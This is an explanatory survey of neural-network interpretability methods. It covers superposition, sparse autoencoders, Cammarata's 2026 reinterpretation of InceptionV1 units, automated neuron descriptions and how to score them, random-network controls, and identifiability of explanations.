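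A researcher who looked only at h's positive activations would find that they all came from inputs with x1 on. The unit would also be active for 95% of the inputs with x1 on, all except those where x2 cancels x1. By the selectivity tests described earlier, h is an excellent detector for x1, and the researcher would not know that it also carries x2. Ablation would reveal the mistake, since setting h to zero stops the network from rebuilding either feature. A list of the most negative examples would also reveal it, but researchers could still disagree about what the unit represents. One might say that two features share the unit, and another that the unit measures a single quantity running from x2 to x1.

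Two hidden units can hold three features in directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is on, its overlaps with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLUs turn these into 1, 0 and 0, matching the input. If the first two are on together, the network outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are the right features at half strength. When Elhage and colleagues made the features common, the trained networks represented only the most important ones. As the features became rarer, the networks represented more of them, arranged first in opposite pairs and then in triangles and pentagons. Large layers can hold far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

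It is reasonable to assume that features are rare in real data. Most positions in an image, for example, contain no horizontal edge, curve or dog's head (Stanford lecture slides, 2026).

The toy model is also less realistic because its hidden units have no activation function. If h went through a ReLU, it would be 0 whenever only x2 was on, and x2 would be lost. With ReLU units, features have to share units through combinations instead. Suppose a cat activates units 1 and 2, and a car activates units 2 and 3. Unit 2 then responds to both, but a later unit can still detect the car by computing ReLU(a2 + a3 − 1). Ten units have 45 such pairs, so they could represent 45 features, as long as only one is on at a time. When a cat and a car appear together, the activations of units 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2 and 1. If units 1 and 3 represent a lamp, the lamp detector then gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, although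 there is no lamp.

### From units to learned features

If networks do pack features in this way, studying units one at a time won't reveal the features, so researchers began to look for the directions behind them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes how it works. The SAE has one very wide hidden layer, sometimes with millions of units, and has to reproduce the activations a that it receives:

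f = ReLU(E·a + c)

rebuilt a = D·f + d

loss = ‖a − rebuilt a‖² + λ·(f1 + f2 + … + fm)

E, D, c and d are weights and biases that training adjusts. With so many hidden units, the SAE could just copy its input. The last term of the loss discourages this by penalising every active feature, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

For the one-unit toy network, a suitable SAE would have two features, ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Each feature corresponds to one of the original inputs, and their difference reconstructs h perfectly. When both inputs are on, h is 0, so the SAE can't recover them.

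In 2024, Anthropic researchers used an SAE to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude. When they held the feature at a high value, Claude talked about the bridge constantly and identified itself as the bridge. Grindrod notes that such demonstrations need values the feature would not usually reach, and that they often break the model.

But Barez and colleagues list several problems with these features, including dead features, which never become active, and duplicates. One feature can also split into several in a larger SAE, or absorb part of another's role. For example, a feature for animals might stay inactive for dogs because a separate dog feature activates instead. Two SAEs with different random starting weights can learn different features. SAEs can also find interpretable-looking features in networks with random weights, so a feature that looks meaningful may have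 nothing to do with what the network learned.

The reconstruction also leaves a lot out. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that passing a language model's residual stream through one of the best SAEs of the time usually made the model predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

Even a perfect list of features would not make the network's weights easy to read. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that because features interact through the narrow residual stream, two features that never occur together can have a large weight between them that does nothing useful. A direction may also have more than one meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steered a language model towards four different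 tasks when added at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated one.

This removes part of the reason for abandoning units, though it doesn't prove that they are a better choice. The case for abandoning them is also weaker because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from SAEs.

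### A second look at InceptionV1

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the people behind the original examples, withdrew his interpretation of them. Cammarata, who now works at the AI company Goodfire, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he describes as a working hypothesis. In his account, superposition requires a second principle of learning. A network normally groups related things together, but once it runs out of units, it supposedly starts to combine unrelated things because they don't interfere. He argues that the evidence for this second principle was a mistake.

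The Chinese news report *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) describes how Nick Cammarata reinterpreted the cat-and-car unit. The early constructed images were misleading because InceptionV1 had trained on so many pictures of cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the images for other units. Cammarata's team changed the procedure so that a constructed image had to activate the network along the same routes as real photographs. This change addresses the weakness that Geirhos and colleagues measured in ordinary constructed images.

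The team also looked at what *lowered* the unit's activation. They concluded that it detects a V shape. Pointed fox faces, flames, the fronts of some cars and the spray from a fireboat all raise it, while round faces, balls and wheels lower it. (InceptionV1 uses ReLUs, so later layers can't see how far below zero the round shapes push the unit's sum.)

The car circuit has a similar explanation. Using gradients and ablation, the team found that the supposed dog units detect a symmetrical object facing the camera. The images constructed for these units showed dogs because dogs were so common in the training data. A car seen from the front is also such an object, so it activates the units, and their output helps classify both cars and dogs. Cammarata adds that no later unit uses the particular combination in which the car was supposed to be hidden. He says he never saw another circuit of this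 kind and knows of no other published example.

That last argument is the most persuasive, because it concerns what the network does with the activations. In the three-unit example above, the combination of units 2 and 3 stores a car only because ReLU(a2 + a3 − 1) can recover it. If nothing in the network computes a function like this, we have no reason to say the car is stored there. But the argument undermines one example, and the superposition hypothesis doesn't depend on that example alone.

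The cat-and-car unit was also part of a wider problem, as InceptionV1's last layer contained almost no units that researchers could interpret easily. Cammarata attributes this to design faults that made the late layers overflow, and to weak tools that made the result look worse. Later designs fixed the faults to improve learning. When he trained a version with these improvements, at the same size and on the same data, he found 99% to 100% of the units in the last layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader units, such as one for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had separate units for specific kinds.

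A retrained network shows that a network of that size, trained on that data, need not have messy units. It can't show what the units in the *original* network were doing, and Leavitt and Morcos's retrained networks had the same limit. To deal with this, Cammarata also retrained the original design, which still produced messy late layers, and followed the least interpretable units he could find. He reports that they had come to respond to too many related things, rather than collecting unrelated things at random.

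### Merging or packing?

高 also describes an experiment meant to force superposition. Cammarata cut layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 units to ten and retrained the network from scratch. No connection bypasses this layer, so all information had to pass through the ten units. All ten were interpretable, but each covered more than a unit in the original layer. One unit for curves and loops replaced about ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two units covered many kinds of circle.

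This looks more like merging than packing, but it isn't decisive. Merging loses distinctions that packing keeps, so the answer depends on whether later layers could still distinguish curves at different angles by comparing the activations of several units. If they couldn't, the network had merged the curves. If later layers can recover more than ten separate features from ten units, the features are in superposition, even if each unit is easy to name. The toy unit h = x1 − x2 would also be easy to name, as "x1 versus x2".

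A fair test would also have to measure how often the features occur together, because the toy model predicts sharing only when they rarely do. Curves and circles may occur together often enough in a small patch of an image that merging them is the better solution under both theories.

Cammarata's team also found that SAE features responded to a range of inputs several times wider than the original units did. 高 suggests that the features researchers believed they had untangled may therefore be artefacts of the SAE. The result counts against the assumption that SAE features are always more specific than units, but it doesn't show that all such features are artefacts, since a network can use a broad feature.

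### Offshoots and replies

Cammarata proposes that some units respond to seemingly unrelated things because of what he calls recursive generalization. A unit starts with one job and takes on related jobs during training, which lead to others in turn. In one language model, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might find the first and last of these hard to connect. 高 gives another illustration, in which a unit for yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

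The broccoli example also shows that a person can connect almost any two things with enough steps, so a plausible chain is weak evidence that training followed it. The "iy" neuron is a better case because Cammarata's claim is about the order of events. If he is right, copies of the model saved during training should show the offshoots appearing one after another, each close to something the neuron already detected. If a unit that detected only cats began to respond to cars, with nothing in between, that would favour superposition. A useful control would be to give the same judges random mixtures of units and count how often they find a convincing chain.

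The essay drew enthusiastic reactions and some sharp criticism. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

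These objections mostly concern how far the essay's conclusions extend, and they do not challenge the V shape or the car circuit. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's main claim, since one could describe every unit correctly and still not understand how millions of them work together. A later reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), counts how many neurons language models need for each token and leaves the meaning of those neurons to a later study.

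Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition, where features share directions, in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Part of her argument is that compression is much more necessary in the stream. The language model Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total, all writing to a stream of only 4,096 numbers. That is 112 neurons for every number in the stream, so their output vectors can't all have directions of their own.

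Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Her remaining reason is that VPD, a method for splitting a model's weights into simpler parts, found fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. This empirical evidence is weaker if VPD misses some parts, and her other reasons are arguments about what training should favour. Still, her position fits the mathematics well. The toy model's hidden units have no activation function, which makes them more like the residual stream than like neurons. Elhage and colleagues could therefore be right about the stream and Cammarata about the neurons.

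### What counts as one concept

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as one concept. The InceptionV1 unit that responds to cat faces and car fronts is polysemantic if those are the concepts, but monosemantic if the concept is "V shape", even though its activations are the same. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the label can depend on what one counts as a single concept, but they also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

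The label can also depend on whether a researcher looks at a neuron's inputs or its output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have almost nothing in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely, so its output can be described in one word. An automated description of when the neuron activates didn't mention "John".

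Weak activations cause a similar difficulty. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the Titanic that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has one job or three depends on which activations we ignore as too weak. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activations) in one language model have a single main job, but acknowledges that this figure depends on the same choice. He thinks the exact number matters little and cares more about why different things share a neuron.

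That seems right, but only for the question of how networks learn. Someone who wants to use a label has to know what it leaves out. "V shape" is a better label than "cats and cars" if it predicts how the unit responds to things that nobody considered when choosing the label. It predicts that a plain V drawn on white paper will activate the unit and that a round-faced cat will not. If the cat does activate it, calling the unit monosemantic doesn't help someone who relies on the label.

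## How do you test a description of a unit?

A description such as "fires on place names" is a hypothesis. It can be wrong because the neuron doesn't fire on some place names, or because it fires on other words.

Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 words of a long text. The description fits 500 words in that text, and the neuron fires on 400 of them. Then

precision = 400 / 500 = 80%

recall = 400 / 1,000 = 40%

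Precision is the share of words fitting the description that make the neuron fire. Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that the description covers. (What Gale and colleagues called precision for the butterfly unit corresponds to recall here, because they used the unit to predict the label and not the label to predict the unit.)

A researcher who reads only the 20 words that activate the neuron most strongly may find no errors in the description. The 100 words that fit the description but don't activate the neuron can't be on that list, and the 600 activations that the description misses may all be weaker. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that asking people whether a description fits the top examples measures only recall.

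One example is a unit that is active for pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect recall, although the unit is inactive for half the animals. The label "dog" has perfect precision but misses the cat. Intersection over union, which counts both kinds of error, is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is also 1 only for "pet". For the place-name neuron, F1 is 0.53. Plain accuracy is useless for a unit that rarely fires. If the text has 100,000 words, the place-name description is right about 99.3% of them, and "never fires" is right about 99.0%.

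Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks and applied them to 18 ways of scoring a description. They started from a correct set of labels and either deleted half of them at random, which makes the concept too narrow, or added labels, which makes it too general. A usable score should fall in both cases. Only five passed: F1, intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation failed when they computed it only on the strongest examples plus a few random ones, as the best-known study of language model neurons did.

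### GPT-4 describes GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave both the describing and the testing to GPT-4. (The initial idea came from Nick Cammarata, who had already co-written *Zoom In* and who published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in 2026.) They covered all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) sets out the steps:

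1. GPT-4 reads five excerpts of 64 tokens that activate the neuron strongly, with the activation at each token, and writes a short description.
2. GPT-4 then gets only the description and some new text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Given the description "place names" and the sentence "They flew from Paris to Lima", with each word as one token, a simulator might predict activations of 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 10. If the actual activations are 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 2, the correlation is 0.81, even though the neuron barely responds to "Lima". Correlation also ignores scale, so halving every prediction would leave the score unchanged.

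Most descriptions scored poorly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average score as 0.151. OpenAI's summary of the work reports that over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8 and that most of these were not very interesting. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than human-written ones. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's activations on them.

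A low score may mean that the description is wrong, that the neuron does something too complicated for a short phrase, or that the simulator failed to apply a good description. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) notes that high scores are also ambiguous, because they may partly reflect the simulator's own skill at spotting patterns.

Bills and colleagues also had a stricter test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move:

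ablation score = 1 − (shift with simulated activations) / (shift with the neuron's mean activation)

The ablation score is 1 if the simulated values leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than the mean. Computing it takes a lot of computer time, so the study mostly used correlation, which seemed a reasonable substitute. Even a perfect ablation score wouldn't show that anyone knew what the neuron does to the output, because accurate simulated values reproduce the neuron's effect, whatever it is.

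### An audit of the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) focused on the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They reported about 1,700 of these, or 0.6% of the total, and drew 300 at random.

To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron fired. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for passages where the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the words fitted the description. On average, precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. In the test sentences, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

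They show how such errors can survive a high score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original score used ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. The top excerpts contain "2000", so the error will probably show up only if "2001" happens to appear in a random one. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of that is

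1 − (1 − 0.001)^5 ≈ 0.5%

The description will nearly always get a perfect score, although half of what it covers is wrong.

The audit may understate recall a little. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, including activations far weaker than those GPT-4 was given when it wrote the description. Picking the top 0.6% of scores, each based on ten excerpts, also favours neurons whose excerpts happened to raise their scores. Neither point makes the descriptions much more useful in practice.

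They then tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers in the way the descriptions imply. For example, GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron's activation changed the answer as expected. This result alone is weak evidence against the descriptions, because a model may spread the year over hundreds of neurons, and the others would still represent the original year.

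The results for groups of neurons are stronger evidence against the descriptions. Huang and colleagues ranked the neurons in each layer by how well a description such as "numbers" had scored, then swapped the top few per cent. On most tasks this worked about as well as swapping random neurons. The swaps worked far better when they chose neurons by measuring which ones were active on the relevant words and inactive elsewhere. In the first layer, a fifth of the neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect. So neurons with the expected effect existed, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them.

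Vague wording is part of the problem. Over 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and a claim like "mentions of pizza and related food items" is hard to test because it is unclear whether mozzarella counts. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium.

### Training models to describe neurons

Choi and colleagues, at the interpretability startup Transluce, described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because the neurons are gated, each has one description for its strongly positive activations and another for its strongly negative ones. For each description, a language model trained for the task wrote 25 candidates. A second model, trained to simulate activations, scored the candidates on other text, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one.

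Generating many candidate descriptions matters because their scores vary widely. In one example, a candidate about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, while another listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The whole process cost about 4.6 cents per neuron.

The automated descriptions of 100 neurons scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55, on text not used to write or choose them. The expert, who was one of the researchers, spent under four minutes and tried about three versions per neuron, while the automated method tried 25. This is a fair comparison of quick methods, but it doesn't show how well a person could do with a day per neuron.

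The rise from 0.151 to 0.61 does not mean that descriptions became four times better, because Choi and colleagues studied a different model and used different text, with 20 top excerpts for every five random ones. When an untrained simulator scored the same descriptions, the averages fell to 0.38 for the machine's descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. The machine's descriptions still scored higher, but the scores depended heavily on the simulator. Choi and colleagues also warn that a trained simulator might learn links between descriptions and activations that make no sense to people.

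In a newer approach, a model describes an SAE feature without seeing any text that activates it. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, add the feature's direction to a language model's internal activations and train the model to describe the feature. In their main set-up, the model's description agreed with an existing one for a little over half of the features in two samples of 1,000. The existing descriptions came from top examples, so they may share the faults of those examples. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't show a description is correct.

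### Would the same test give the same score again?

Simulating every token is slow. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a cheaper test called detection, in which a language model reads the description and some whole excerpts, then decides which excerpts should activate the feature. EleutherAI estimated that its methods could describe 1.5 million SAE features of GPT-2 for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

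van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, checked how repeatable such scores are for SAE features in two language models. They used a measure that is 1 if all the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between features, and about 0 if none of it does:

| What changed between tests | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| The random draw of examples | −0.02 and −0.05 | 0.18 and 0.07 |
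| The wording of the description | 0.86 and 0.93 | 0.82 and 0.93 |

Rewording a description made little difference, but drawing new examples from the same collection of text almost completely changed which features scored well. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores varied much less. Across four collections of text, the smaller model's mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69.

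A score averaged over hundreds of units can be informative even when each unit's score is mostly due to chance. Scores for neurons may be more reliable than scores for SAE features, but anyone who picks out a neuron because it scored 0.9 should still score it again on fresh examples before relying on its description.

### Descriptions of what a unit does

All of these scores concern the inputs that activate a unit. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues instead described units by their effect on the model's output. One of their methods uses the model's final weights to find the tokens that a unit's output vector favours most. Another increases the unit's activation on a few prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both methods, a language model then describes the list of tokens.

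A description of a unit should cover both what activates it and what it makes more likely. One unit was active on sentences about business competition and made words about war more likely. Either description alone would be misleading, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The neuron that makes "John" more likely, whether the name refers to the Gospel author or the password-cracking program, is a similar case.

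They tested descriptions in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. A description that is much too broad can still pass this test. For the output test, they raised the unit's activation while the model continued prompts such as "I think", and did the same with each of two random units. A second language model read the three sets of text and had to pick the one that matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

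Descriptions from top examples did better on the input test, and those from outputs did better on the output test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of description usually gave the best results on both tests. Even so, the judge matched only about half of the descriptions of units in the MLP layers to the right text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually, which may make its units harder to steer with.

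### Automated experimenters

A fixed set of examples may not contain the input that would expose a mistake. If a neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't", the description "the word stop" could pass many tests before someone tries "stop here". Automated experimenters search for such inputs.

MAIA (2024) was an early system for testing descriptions of units. Atkinson and Feucht describe it as a language model with tools for studying image networks. It can look up the images that activate a unit most, generate an image, edit an image and record the result, and then decide what to try next. If a unit is active on an image of a dog lying on grass, MAIA could replace the grass with sand and then replace the dog with a cat.

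*NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating language models to describe polysemantic neurons, which no single phrase can cover. It treats the text that activates a neuron as a mixture of topics and tries to describe each one separately. However, it scores each description on its own group of texts. High scores on every group wouldn't show that the descriptions together predict when the neuron fires in ordinary, unsorted text.

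If an experimenter keeps revising a description of a unit until it fits the results, the description may still not hold for other inputs. The final version therefore needs a test on inputs that were not used in the revisions.

### Tests with people

People can also predict a unit's activation from examples, without a written description. Judy Borowski and colleagues asked participants which of two photographs activated a unit more strongly. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time when shown constructed images, and 92% of the time when shown natural photographs that activated the unit strongly. The natural photographs were meant only as a baseline, but without them 82% would have looked like a clear success for constructed images.

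Roland Zimmermann and colleagues used a similar task in 2023 to compare nine image classifiers of different sizes and designs. Units in the larger models were no easier to predict, and none of the newer models had more predictable units than InceptionV1, from 2014. This suggests that networks don't become easier to understand as they grow, at least for image classifiers and the kind of understanding this task measures.

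However, a rough idea of the unit is often enough for this task, because one photograph activates the unit strongly and the other hardly at all. Someone who thinks a dog unit responds to animals in general will still choose a photograph of a dog over one of a teapot. Oikarinen and colleagues consider Zimmermann's test close to a measure that failed their checks, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a score ranks a positive example above a negative one.

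Asking people about inputs from the whole range of activations costs more. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) used 180 inputs per neuron with three raters for each, at about $2.20 per description. The expected error in the estimated correlation was still 20% to 25%.

### What to compare a score with

A description's score is hard to interpret without knowing what a wrong description would score. The simplest control is to shuffle the descriptions so that each is paired with a different unit. When Huang and colleagues paired descriptions with random neurons, the average F1 was 0.00, compared with 0.56 for the real pairs. The descriptions therefore contained a good deal of information about their neurons, even though they were often wrong.

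The same control can also cast doubt on an apparent success. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise a description's concept from 16 neurons with similar descriptions, and it reached an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.69 using 16 random neurons. Nearly all of that performance therefore came from training a classifier on 16 neurons, rather than from choosing the neurons by their descriptions.

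Tests that change a unit also need a comparison with a random unit that resembles it. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) removed SAE features whose output weights pointed clearly towards one group of related tokens. They compared each with another feature from the same layer that was active at the same position and had an output of similar size. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing the chosen feature changed the expected token's score more than removing the control did. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. Some of this difference is expected because they chose features that directly raise those tokens' scores, but the result shows that later layers don't cancel this effect.

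A test of whether single units are special should compare them with random directions in the same layer, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for BERT.

Finally, a description should be tested on text that wasn't used to write it or to choose it from among the candidates. Choi and colleagues used separate text for all three steps, and their scores fell by only 0.04 on average between the text used for choosing and the text used for testing. Both sets of text came from the same mixture of chat and web pages, however, so the small drop doesn't show that the descriptions would hold for novels or computer code.

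## What do the methods report on systems whose workings are already known?

Tests on fresh text and comparisons with random units show how well a description fits a unit, but nobody has the correct description of a unit in a large network to check it against. Researchers can instead try the methods on a system they already understand, or on one where there is nothing to find. They tested measures of input importance in the same way, using simulated data, and found the faults of Garson's index.

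### A chip that runs video games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers know how this chip works at every level, from the instructions it carries out down to its 3,510 transistors, which are electrical switches. Jonas and Kording used a simulation that gives the state of every transistor while the chip starts up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

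"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed one transistor at a time from a simulated MOS 6502 chip and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. Someone who didn't know how the chip works might mistakenly conclude that some of its transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

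The transistors make up simple parts, such as adders, that any program can use. A transistor presumably matters only for Donkey Kong because the other two games don't need that part while starting up, though a fourth game might.

The recordings were misleading in a similar way. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on like the firing of a brain cell, and plotted how often a transistor switched against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors switched much more often at a particular brightness, but the five they show have no direct role in setting pixel brightness. The pattern probably reflects differences between stages of the game. A transistor that is busy during a stage with a dark screen will seem to respond to dark pixels.

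Jonas and Kording think removing parts of the chip would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one operation, such as a single sum, instead of running a whole game.

### How far a chip resembles a trained network

One objection to comparing the chip with a neural network is that nobody trained the chip. Its designers made it to run any program, and the games are stored outside it, so it is unsurprising that no transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. Training adjusts a network's hidden units to do well on the same kind of data that researchers later use to test them, so a unit in an image classifier is much more likely to correspond to something in the images. Hidden units also have many more inputs than transistors, and whether a game starts is a cruder measure than a change in loss.

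Jonas and Kording accept that chips and brains differ greatly, but see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain. The difference does seem to limit what we can conclude about neural networks, because results from a chip can't show that hidden units lack meanings. They do show that a unit can have a clear preference, or be necessary for exactly one task, without having the function this suggests, and inferring a unit's function from such evidence is no safer in a network.

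Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, repeated the removals on a small neural network that plays Space Invaders. They produced both its weights and its pattern of connections with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best of many candidate networks. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person.

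When Fakhar and Hilgetag removed one unit at a time, two of the input units looked most important and unit 0 seemed to contribute almost nothing. But when they cut one connection at a time, the most damaging cut was to the loop from unit 0 to itself. This did more harm than removing unit 0 and all 11 of its connections. The loop lets the unit inhibit itself, so without it the unit may be active at the wrong times, which can be worse than having no unit at all.

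They then removed many combinations of units and calculated each unit's Shapley value, its average effect on the score across those combinations. Unit 0 now ranked first. This ranking can't be treated as the correct answer, because nobody knows independently how the evolved network works. But the experiment shows that removing parts one at a time can give contradictory results even in a very small network.

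### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They used the usual analysis of the time and deliberately ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. They found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks with random weights, including the saliency maps that hardly changed when the weights did. Some are as easy to fix as the salmon result. In the paper's own example, several patterns of activation in a BERT model with random weights correlate with whether a film review is positive. Testing 768 unrelated numbers at the usual 5% level will produce about 38 such correlations by chance, and a standard correction removes them.

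Other cases remain after the correction, because a random network still carries information about its input. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) looked for face units in 100 versions of AlexNet with random weights. The last convolutional layer has 43,264 units, counting each position separately. On average, 250 of them responded significantly more to faces than to other images. At the threshold used, one in 1,000, only about 43 would be expected to do so by chance. The units also responded more strongly to new faces than to other objects, and to whole faces than to scrambled ones. Images constructed to activate them looked like faces, although one of the two construction methods used a generator trained on photographs, which favours realistic pictures.

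Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) dispute this in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*. They used a much stricter threshold and required the preference to hold on a second set of images. None of their 20 untrained networks had units that met both criteria for faces, bodies or scenes, while trained networks reliably did. Some units in untrained networks passed a looser threshold, but their preferences did not hold consistently on the second set.

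The two studies disagree about how well the weak preferences carry over to new images. Either way, finding units with a significant preference for faces is not enough to show that a network learned to detect faces. A researcher also needs to know how many units pass the same test in an untrained copy of the network.

SAE features need this control too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then judged whether the tokens highlighted in other examples activated the feature. The scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions of the largest model. For small models, the trained version scored higher. In another control,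 each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

That control suggests why features from a random network can score well. The word "the" still starts from the same vector every time, so some direction in the activations will respond to it reliably. "Fires on 'the'" is then a correct description, but its high score isn't evidence of something the network learned. Features from trained models did respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those from random models mostly stayed tied to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores can't establish that SAEs find anything of interest in trained models.

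*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making the comparison routine. Apply the method to the trained network and to B random versions of it, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random versions matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The control can greatly change how impressive a result looks. Researchers have predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations on their names, which suggests that the model contains a map. In Pythia-160M, much of the location information is already in the token vectors, which account for about 45% of the variation in location before any layer has processed them. Random layers reduce this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers do clearly better than the random ones.

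In a trained BERT, every layer predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 random versions. Random layers also pass on some information about sentiment, and this comparison measures only what training added, so the result doesn't mean that the trained layers lack such information.

### Several explanations of one network

Several explanations may beat a random network equally well, so beating one doesn't show that an explanation is correct. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence is enough to determine its value. In the same sense, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests researchers have agreed on.

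The XOR network used throughout shows how this can fail. Here are two explanations of it:

| | Counting | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| h1 represents | how many inputs are on (0, 1 or 2) | whether at least one input is on |
| h2 represents | whether both are on | whether both are on |
| Output | the count, minus 2 if both are on | 1 if at least one is on but not both, otherwise 0 |

Both explanations give the right output for all four inputs. They differ when the network runs on (0, 1) with h1 set to 2, its value on (1, 1). The output is then 2 − 2·0 = 2, as the counting explanation predicts. The logic explanation wrongly predicts 1.

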